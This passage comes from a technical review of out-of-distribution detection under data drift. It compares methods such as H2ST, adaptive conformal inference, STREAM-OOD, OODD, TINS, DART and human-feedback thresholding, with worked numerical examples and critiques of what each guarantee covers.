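For these digits, accuracy on known inputs rose in every row, and detection of unknown inputs fell in the first row. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez instead describe the method as detecting more unknown inputs while slightly reducing accuracy on known ones. Results also varied widely between runs, and none of the three gains in the average of the two accuracies was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

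The third step needs labels for each new class, and the method stores all earlier training data. For a fixed list of classes, as in Temp-SCONE and T-QPM, only the first two steps would apply. An engineer could repeat them in each period, which would require training one extra model per class. The missing class would then drift along with the others, which is useful, but nothing ensures that it would resemble the unknown inputs that arrive.

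### Statistical tests in place of a threshold

*H2ST* (Liu, Zhao and Guo, 2025) removes the threshold on the score. The network learns a series of tasks, and the method stores some examples of each. For every task, a small classifier is trained to distinguish the stored examples from the incoming inputs, using the network's internal features. If both come from the same task, the classifier should reach only about 50% accuracy. An accuracy clearly different from 50% means that the new inputs do not belong to that task.

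The cut-off for "clearly" depends on the window size and the significance level. With ten stored and ten incoming inputs and a 5% level, the classifier must get at least 15 of 20 right (or at least 15 wrong). With 100 of each, 115 out of 200 is enough. Unlike a threshold on the scores, this cut-off does not depend on their scale, so it would still apply if a retrained network produced larger logits.

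The system runs the tests one after another until the input passes one, then uses that task's labels. With ten equally common tasks, a familiar input needs 5.5 tests on average, while an unknown input has to fail all ten.

Liu, Zhao and Guo designed this method for streams that bring new tasks, and it has a weakness when known classes change in appearance. Its two-sample test, adapted from a method for detecting covariate shift, responds to any difference between the samples. Cars in the snow can therefore fail it just as deer do, unless the stored examples already include snow. An input's result also depends partly on its neighbours, since a single deer among nine cars can change only one of the 20 answers.

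### Adaptive conformal inference

With feedback after each decision, a simple rule can keep an error rate on target through almost any kind of drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed one for prediction sets, such as a range of values that should contain tomorrow's result 90% of the time. The rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the rate used to set the current percentile, and γ is the step size. The error err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside.

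For a detector, err(t) would be 1 when it rejects a familiar input, and α(t) would be the percentile at which it places the threshold. Take a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. Starting from the 5th percentile, suppose the detector rejects one familiar input and accepts the next two:

- 0.05 + 0.005 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.04525
- 0.04525 + 0.005 × (0.05 − 0) = 0.0455
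- 0.0455 + 0.005 × (0.05 − 0) = 0.04575

One wrong rejection lowers the percentile as much as 19 correct acceptances raise it, so these effects balance when the detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the average error differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With these values the limit is 191/T, or 19 percentage points after 1,000 familiar inputs and 1.9 points after 10,000. It provably holds however the data change. A step size of 0.05 would tighten the limit to 2 points after 1,000 inputs, but a single wrong rejection would then move the threshold from the 5th percentile to the 0.25th. A second wrong rejection immediately afterwards would push α(t) below zero, and the detector would then accept every input, including deer.

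The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee for data that do not drift. A detector that rejected no familiar inputs for 19 days and all of them on the twentieth would meet a 5% target if traffic were equal each day. The guarantee also does not limit how many unknown inputs the detector accepts.

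The method did well on share prices, where no human labels were needed because each day's prices showed whether the last prediction had been right. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage over two-year stretches stayed close to the target, while a fixed percentile failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

An OOD detector gets no such answer, because nothing in the stream shows whether a rejected photograph was of a snowy car or a deer. The engineer could count every rejection as an error, but the rule would then hold the total rejection rate at 5%, which brings back the problem with the contaminated window. If 20% of inputs were unknown, at least three-quarters of those would pass in the long run. The missing answers have to come from people, as in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback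 for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025).

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) turns the predictions of a pre-trained forecasting model into anomaly scores that adapt without retraining. The forecast error can be measured without human labels by comparing each forecast with the next measurement, but this comparison cannot distinguish a fault from a change in normal behaviour when the error is large.

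*An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the share of rejected inputs that were in fact familiar. If a detector rejects 100 photographs and five show known classes, the rate is 5%. Controlling this rate makes sense when people have to look at every rejected input. However, the usual test for whether an input is familiar compares its score with those of known familiar inputs, so drift in the familiar data could undermine this guarantee too.

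A general proof also supports moving thresholds, but only weakly. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies alarms that trigger retraining and proves that the best sequence of thresholds does at least as well as the best fixed one. This has to be true, because a sequence can repeat the same value, and it does not show that any particular rule will find a good sequence. The paper's own rule tries three versions of the model after each alarm and compares their accuracy on labelled data, which is again unavailable on an unlabelled stream.

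### Waiting for changes that last

A single low score may be chance, but an hour of low scores is not, so time can provide some of the evidence that single scores do not. *STREAM-OOD* (Khalili, Bardey and Smyth, 2026) applies this idea to 1,440 hours of traffic-camera video from 30 intersections in New York, with 679 marked events. The events last from about three minutes to more than 12 hours. They include rare vehicles, but also rain, snow, construction and tilted cameras, so many are covariate shifts that a classifier might handle well.

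STREAM-OOD standardises a novelty score, which is high for unusual frames, and looks for a lasting rise. At each frame, it combines the new score with an estimate of how likely a change is. Older methods treat this likelihood as constant, whereas STREAM-OOD uses a small network to estimate it from the current score, its latest movement and its recent average. A gate also restricts updates to the reference data during a suspected event, which is meant to keep unusual frames from being treated as normal traffic.

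Khalili and colleagues give a lower limit on the average delay:

delay ≥ log(1/ε) / D

Here ε is the probability of a false alarm, assumed to be small, and D is the KL divergence of the score distribution after the change from the one before it. For normally distributed scores and ε = 0.001, a shift of three standard deviations takes at least 1.5 frames to detect, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes at least 55. No method can therefore confirm gradual drift quickly.

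| Method | Delay (frames) | False alarms per hour | Alerts per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum of the scores (CUSUM) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Constant likelihood of change, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Likelihood estimated by the network | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The learned version is better on every measure. It did only slightly worse at ten intersections that were not in its training data, with a delay of 3.2 frames and 1.7 false alarms per hour. But even 1.6 false alarms per hour of normal video would add up to 48 an hour across 30 cameras.

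The network also learned from events whose start and end people had marked, so the method needs labels before deployment. The gate can hold back updates during a snowstorm, but somebody still has to decide whether the detector should flag snow or adapt to it, which is the question Balachandran's proof raises.

### Updating the score from the stream

These methods don't change the score, so they can't increase the separation between familiar and unknown inputs. Other methods use the stream to learn what the current unknown inputs look like. An early example, *Adaptive Outlier Optimization for Test-time Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), updates the detector with test inputs provisionally sorted into familiar and unknown. In *OODD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that such updates can make a network forget and harm its classification. Their method leaves the network unchanged and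 keeps a dictionary of features from likely unknown inputs.

OODD first measures how similar an input's features are to stored features from the training images. The inputs with the lowest similarity go into the dictionary, where they replace entries that look more familiar. The final score is

S = similarity to familiar features − similarity to the dictionary

Suppose a deer and a snowy car have similarities of 0.70 and 0.72 to the familiar features, too close to tell apart. Once the dictionary contains several deer, the new deer might have a similarity of 0.90 to the dictionary, and the car 0.40. Subtracting these from the first similarities gives scores of −0.20 for the deer and 0.32 for the car.

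To test this under drift, Yang, Zhu and colleagues kept CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and changed the source of unknown images twice during the stream. The table gives FPR95.

| Order of unknown images | Textures | Places365 | SVHN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, Places365, SVHN | 35.3% | 53.6% | 18.7% | 35.9% |
| Places365, SVHN, Textures | 45.4% | 50.6% | 17.8% | 37.9% |
| SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 42.4% | 58.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
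| Without OODD | 53.6% | 60.7% | 51.8% | 55.3% |

The dictionary helps in every case, but by very different amounts. Each collection has its lowest FPR95 when it comes first. Places365 improves by ten points when it comes first and two when it comes last. This is probably because the dictionary ranks its entries by how unfamiliar they look, not by age, so very odd images from an earlier source can stay in it indefinitely.

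*TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tackles this with a buffer. It uses CLIP to compare each image with the known class names and with "negative" texts that describe other things, starting with 2,000 words far from the known classes. When an image scores low, TINS learns a new text vector that matches the image but stays away from the average images of the known classes, and adds it to a bank of up to 2,000.

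Once the bank is full, vectors displaced from it go into the buffer. When the buffer fills, TINS merges the better half of it with the bank, keeps a random 2,000 of the resulting 3,000 or so vectors, and empties the buffer. This design is meant to forget old entries. Each has about a two-thirds chance of surviving a merger, so at most about 30% of the original bank is likely to remain after three mergers.

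With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and four collections of unknown images arriving in four different orders, the buffer reduced average FPR95 from 14.1% to 9.6%. The order still affected the results. With the buffer, FPR95 on Textures was 10.1% when that collection came first and 22.8% when it came last, the latter down from 37.2% without the buffer.

TINS also addresses a threshold problem that these methods create. The original score divides an image's match with the known classes by its total match with the known classes and the negative texts, so adding negatives lowers every score, even when the images stay the same. If the known classes contribute 1 and the first 2,000 negatives contribute 0.25, the score is 0.80. Another 2,000 similar negatives would lower it to 0.67, and a threshold of 0.75 would then reject a familiar image that it used to accept. TINS averages the negatives within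 groups instead of adding them up, so the size of the bank matters much less. OODD's scores can shift for a similar reason as its dictionary fills with closer matches.

TINS performs worse when unknown inputs are rare. In a test with photographs of scenes as the unknown data, FPR95 was 2.5% when the stream contained equal numbers of familiar and unknown images. It rose to 3.5% with ten familiar images for each unknown one, and to 12.2% with 50. A deployed system may well see an even smaller proportion of unknown inputs.

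In both drift tests, only the unknown data changed. This is the reverse of the T-QPM experiments, where the familiar photographs drift and each collection of unknown images stays the same. Yang, Feng and colleagues also tested TINS on sketches and other renderings of ImageNet classes, but they took the reference images for each test from the same set, so the familiar data did not drift there either.

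The difference matters because drift could cause the dictionary to lower the scores of familiar inputs. OODD's stored familiar features come from the training data and never change. If the first snow lowers the cars' similarity to those features, some snowy cars will enter the dictionary of likely unknowns. The next snowy car might then have a similarity of 0.60 to the familiar features and 0.95 to the dictionary, for a score of −0.35, which is lower than the deer's. Yang, Zhu and colleagues saw a mild version of this without drift. When they made the dictionary very large, familiar images accumulated in it and detection got worse.

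### When familiar and unknown inputs drift together

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, test the missing case. They reason that bad weather affects the deer as well as the car, so both groups of features should move together. Their method, DART, keeps two moving reference points, the average features of apparently familiar inputs and of apparently unknown ones. An input at distance d₁ from the first and d₂ from the second gets the score

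1 − d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

An input at distances 2 and 6 from the reference points scores 0.75. If snow shifts all the features by the same amount and the reference points move with them, the distances and the score stay the same.

DART splits each new batch into two groups at the score that best separates them. It then ignores extreme cases and moves the reference points towards the new group averages by exponential averaging. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because noise and blur damage different layers.

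Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of severe corruption to both the familiar and the unknown images. With ImageNet as the familiar data, DART's average FPR95 was 19.2%, compared with 59.3% for ODIN, the best of the existing detectors. With CIFAR-100, it was 52.7% for DART and 75.8% for the best alternative. Detectors that rely on stored training statistics often did worst. On corrupted ImageNet, the simplest Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 26%, far below chance, which means it mostly ranked unknown images as more familiar than the familiar ones. DART also kept working when the type of corruption changed partway through the stream, for example from noise to snow.

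Half of each batch in the main tests was unknown, which favours the method. The splitting step always produces two groups, even when a batch contains only one kind of input. In a batch of purely familiar inputs with symmetrical scores, it would label about half of them unknown, and the second reference point would drift towards the familiar data. The two reference points can also swap places. DART checks for this at regular intervals by comparing them with groups based on maximum softmax probability. Without the check, detection collapsed under some kinds of noise.

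DART's network stays frozen, so the tests do not cover the changes that retraining causes. A score based on relative distance might let a fixed threshold keep working when the weather changes, which is the aim of a temporal penalty. But Lee and colleagues report FPR95 and AUROC, as do the OODD and TINS papers. None of these results show how many inputs a threshold set at the start of the stream would have accepted at the end.

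## Using human labels to control false positives

People can check some of the inputs that pass a threshold to estimate how many unknown inputs are getting through. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses such checks to adjust the threshold during deployment. The method is intended for applications like medical imaging, where accepting a scan of an unfamiliar disease does more harm than sending a familiar scan to a doctor.

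In OpenOOD, a standard set of detection tests, thresholds that accept 95% of familiar inputs also accept between 60% and 96% of unknown ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead set a limit on the false positive rate, such as 5%, and look for the lowest threshold that meets it. That threshold accepts the largest share of familiar inputs, so it sends the fewest of them to people.

### Correcting for inputs that nobody checks

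A person labels every rejected input as known or unknown. Each accepted input gets a label only with a small probability p.

The labels are therefore a lopsided sample. A deer that scores below the threshold always gets a label, while one that scores above it usually does not. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each labelled deer from above the threshold as 1/p deer. Its average contribution is then

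p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1

which is the same as for a rejected deer. The estimated false positive rate at any candidate threshold is the total weight of the labelled unknown inputs above it, divided by the total weight of all labelled unknown inputs.

Suppose p = 0.1, and 100 deer arrive while the threshold is 6.7. Of these, 90 score below the threshold and ten score above it. People see all 90 rejected deer and, on average, one of the other ten. That deer counts as ten, so the estimate is 10 / (90 + 10) = 10%, which is correct. Without the weight, the estimate would be 1/91, or about 1%.

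The same labels work for other thresholds. If five of the 90 rejected deer scored between 6 and 6.7, the estimate for a threshold of 6 is 15 / 100 = 15%. A deer's weight depends only on the threshold in use when it arrived, so old labels remain useful after the threshold changes. They can also be used after retraining if the engineer has stored the images.

Yamada and colleagues divide by the total weight in their later method. Vishwakarma and colleagues divide by the number of unknown inputs. Their proof that the estimate is right on average requires this number to include the deer that nobody checked, which the system cannot count. Counting only the labelled deer would give 10/91, or 11%, in the example, which is a small error on the safe side.

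### A safety margin that shrinks

The estimate is noisy when p is small. In the example, there is a 35% chance that people see none of the ten accepted deer, which gives an estimate of 0%. There is a 19% chance that they see two, which gives 18%. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore add a safety margin ψ, called an upper confidence bound, and choose the lowest threshold for which

estimated false positive rate + ψ ≤ 5%

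The margin is

ψ = √( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] )

N is the number of unknown inputs so far, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound ever fails. The factor c grows as p gets smaller, because each random check then carries more weight. At a false positive rate of 5%, lowering p from 0.2 to 0.01 raises c from about 1.2 to about 6 and makes the margin more than twice as wide.

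At first N is so small that the margin alone exceeds 5%, so no threshold qualifies. The detector rejects every input, and people label them all. Once the margin drops below 5%, the detector starts to accept the highest-scoring inputs. Quadrupling the number of unknown inputs roughly halves the margin, and the threshold keeps falling towards the best value.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid at one time chosen in advance. Here the algorithm checks the estimate after every input and at every candidate threshold, and each check adds another chance of error. The log L term corrects for the number of thresholds, and the log log term corrects for repeating the checks over time with no fixed end.

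The labels are also not independent, since earlier labels set the threshold and so affect which deer people see next. But the next deer's weight averages one whatever has happened so far, so the accumulated error does not tend to rise or fall. Such a process is called a martingale, and Vishwakarma and colleagues base their margin on a known bound for martingales.

Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true false positive rate stays within the limit at all times after a starting period. It assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed mixture, that extreme scores are rare, and, implicitly, that the labels are correct. The limit applies to all unknown inputs together, so if one kind of animal made up 4% of them, the detector could accept every animal of that kind and still meet a 5% limit.

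The margin in the theorem is too wide for practical use. With δ = 0.2 and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the margin falls to 5% only after about 16,600 unknown inputs. The experiments use a formula of the same form with smaller constants, and its margin falls to 5% after about 330. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose those constants by simulating coin tosses and keeping the failure rate below 5%. The simulation counted failures at each toss separately and for only one quantity, so the formal guarantee does not cover the margin used in the experiments.

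### Tests with steady unknown inputs

In the main simulation, familiar scores have a mean of 5.5 and unknown scores a mean of −6, both with a standard deviation of 4. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would let through about 11% of unknown ones. With p = 0.2, the human-feedback method kept this rate below 5% over 100,000 inputs, while a version without the safety margin exceeded the limit. The table gives averages over ten runs.

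| Unknown share of the stream | Inputs before the detector accepts any | Inputs until the rate stays within 2.5 points of the limit | Inputs until it stays within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 | 40,240 |

The first column of results corresponds to about 354 unknown inputs in every row, so if only one input in 1,000 were unknown, people would have to label roughly 354,000 inputs before the detector could accept anything. The later columns vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 38,000 inputs.

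Vishwakarma and colleagues also ran the method on CIFAR-10 with six existing scores, including energy and the Mahalanobis distance. They report that it again kept false positives to 5% or less when the unknown data did not change, while the fixed threshold exceeded 5%.

### When the unknown inputs change

Changes in familiar inputs do not affect the false positive rate at a given threshold. When Vishwakarma and colleagues lowered the mean familiar score from 5.5 to 5, the method stayed within its false positive limit and coverage fell. If the first snow lowered only the cars' scores, the detector would reject more cars and people would have more to label, but it would not let more deer through.

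A change in the unknown inputs can push the false positive rate above its limit. In one simulation, their mean score rises from −6 to −5 halfway through. By then the algorithm has about 10,000 unknown inputs of the old kind, which keep its estimate of the false positive rate too low. To correct this, Vishwakarma and colleagues use a window containing only the most recent labelled unknown inputs.

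They plot the resulting delays without printing the values, but the margin formula gives rough estimates. With a window of 5,000, the false positive rate should jump from about 3.5% to 5.9% and fall back below 5% after some 7,000 inputs. With a window of 10,000, it should jump to 6.5% and take about 25,000 inputs to fall back below 5%. Without a window, it would still be slightly too high at the end of the run, 50,000 inputs after the change. However, a shorter window permanently widens the margin, to about 1.5 points for 5,000 against 1.1 for 10,000, and therefore lowers coverage.

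Vishwakarma and colleagues found the same trade-off on real images. Their unknown data were first handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, then Tiny ImageNet, Places365 and CIFAR-100, which are harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10.

A more cautious response to a detected change is to restart. The algorithm empties the window and rejects every input until it has enough new evidence. False positives drop to zero at once, but so does coverage. At the rates in the table, each restart means labelling about 1,800 consecutive inputs if 20% of the stream is unknown, and about 14,000 if 2.5% is. Restarting also can't undo the false positives on deer accepted before the algorithm detects the change. In the tests, a window of 5,000 detected changes early but limited coverage afterwards, and Vishwakarma and colleagues preferred 10,000.

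The experiments cannot have used the change-detection rule exactly as printed. The rule signals a change when the estimate at the previous threshold, minus the margin, exceeds 5%. But the algorithm has just chosen that threshold so that the estimate *plus* the margin is at most 5%. In a window of 5,000, one more label can move the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the rule would never signal a change. The experiments did detect changes, so the code probably tests an older threshold or updates the threshold less often.

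### Learning a better score from the same labels

Yamada and colleagues also aim to improve separation. Their method, ASAT (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold), uses the labelled unknown inputs to train a new score. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai (2025) similarly trains a detector on human-labelled samples, along with a classifier.

ASAT leaves the image network unchanged and trains a small two-layer network on its features. Training minimises

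−coverage + 1.5 × false positive rate

with sigmoids in place of the hard counts. Coverage comes from a fixed set of familiar training images, and the false positive rate from the weighted labels. At first the score is retrained after every 100 new unknown inputs, and later after every 500 or 1,000. ASAT then discards the threshold found in training and picks a new one with the safety margin.

The weights let ASAT change the score and the threshold together. A deer's weight reflects how likely people were to see its image when it arrived, given the score and threshold in use at the time. ASAT can apply any later score to the stored image, and the weighted count is still correct on average. It can therefore use the same kind of margin for each new score.

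Every extra score is one more chance for a margin to fail, so the proof divides the total failure probability δ among the scores. The k-th score gets δ/(2k²), so the first gets δ/2 and the second δ/8. However many scores there are, these add up to less than δ. Smaller failure probabilities require wider margins. After 40 updates, with δ = 0.2 and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the formal margin is about 1.5 times as wide as for a fixed score.

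The proof also requires data that the network was not trained on, because the false positive rate measured on deer it was trained to reject would be too low. Yamada and colleagues prove their guarantee for a "calibration-safe" variant, which evaluates each new score only on inputs that arrive after that score was trained. The old score stays in use until there is enough evidence for the new one.

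Yamada and colleagues did not run this variant. Their experiments reuse the training labels to set the threshold, with a margin based on simulation, and they leave open why this works well. In their simulations, ASAT needed about 500 unknown inputs before it could accept anything. The safe variant would probably delay every new score by at least that much, but early training rounds are only 100 unknown inputs apart.

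With CIFAR-10 as the known data and similar-looking images as the unknown data, ASAT kept false positives below 5%. Its coverage was initially lower than the fixed-score method's because ASAT used a wider margin, but it later became higher. When both methods started from the energy score, Yamada and colleagues report an improvement in coverage of over 40% by the end, but don't say whether this means percentage points. ASAT's coverage also exceeded the best possible with any threshold on the original score at 5% false positives. An ordinary classifier trained on the collected data to separate known from unknown inputs exceeded the 5% false positive limit.

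A learned score specialises in the unknown inputs it has seen, which is a drawback when they change. After a switch from Places365 to CIFAR-100, ASAT at first exceeded the limit by more than the fixed-score method did, then recovered. Switches to unknown images that were easier to recognise caused no violations.

These tests measure the false positive rate over the last 50,000 inputs, which can hide a short failure. If the rate were 10% for 5,000 inputs after a change and 4% the rest of the time, the reported figure would be 4.6%.

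Yamada and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The guarantee assumes that the unknown data do not change, although restarting after each detected change could make it apply to each stable stretch. They have not tested covariate shift. The fixed set of familiar images would go out of date in a stream like CLEAR, and ASAT would keep learning to accept old cars without using the labels on snowy cars it had wrongly rejected.

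The third limit is that ASAT treats every human label as correct. If a detector receives 200 unknown inputs and 800 familiar ones, and accepts ten of the unknown and 760 of the familiar, its true false positive rate is 5%. If people mislabel 1% of the familiar inputs as unknown, the estimated rate rises to about 8.5% on average, and the threshold becomes stricter than necessary. If they instead mislabel accepted unknown inputs as familiar, the estimate falls and the threshold lets too many unknown inputs through.

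### What the labels cost

Vishwakarma and colleagues do not report how many labels their method used. Yamada and colleagues report this for ASAT, in simulations with 100,000 inputs, 20% of them unknown. The scores start from the same distributions as in the earlier simulation, where the best possible coverage at a 5% limit is 89.1%.

| Probability p of checking an accepted input | Labels used | False positives | Coverage |
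|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36,235 | 3.96% | 86.8% |
| 0.1 | 39,257 | 4.24% | 87.4% |
| 0.2 | 46,229 | 4.23% | 87.4% |
| 0.4 | 59,535 | 4.25% | 87.5% |

More checking requires more labels but barely changes the result, so a small p is better here. Most of the labels do not depend on p. Extrapolating the table to p = 0 suggests that about 33,000 come from rejected inputs and the initial period when people label everything.

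A stricter limit on false positives requires far more human labelling. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, people had to label the first 66,000 inputs instead of the first 2,500, and coverage at the end of the run was only 49.6%, out of a possible 71.1%.

A temporal penalty does not need these labels, because it uses the familiar images the engineer already needs for retraining (33,000 over the ten labelled periods of the original CLEAR). But it does not measure how many deer pass the threshold in deployment.

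The difference in cost depends on what happens to rejected inputs. If they get no answer, human feedback means paying for all 36,000 or more labels. If a doctor or inspector examines them anyway, the only extra labels are those from the random checks, about 3,300 per 100,000 inputs at p = 0.05.

An engineer could also combine the two approaches by training with a temporal penalty, keeping the first period's threshold, and using random checks only to measure false positives, as a direct test of a fixed threshold requires. If 20,000 of the inputs were unknown deer and the detector accepted 4% of them, checking one accepted input in 20 would reveal about 40 of those 800 deer. The estimated false positive rate would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.
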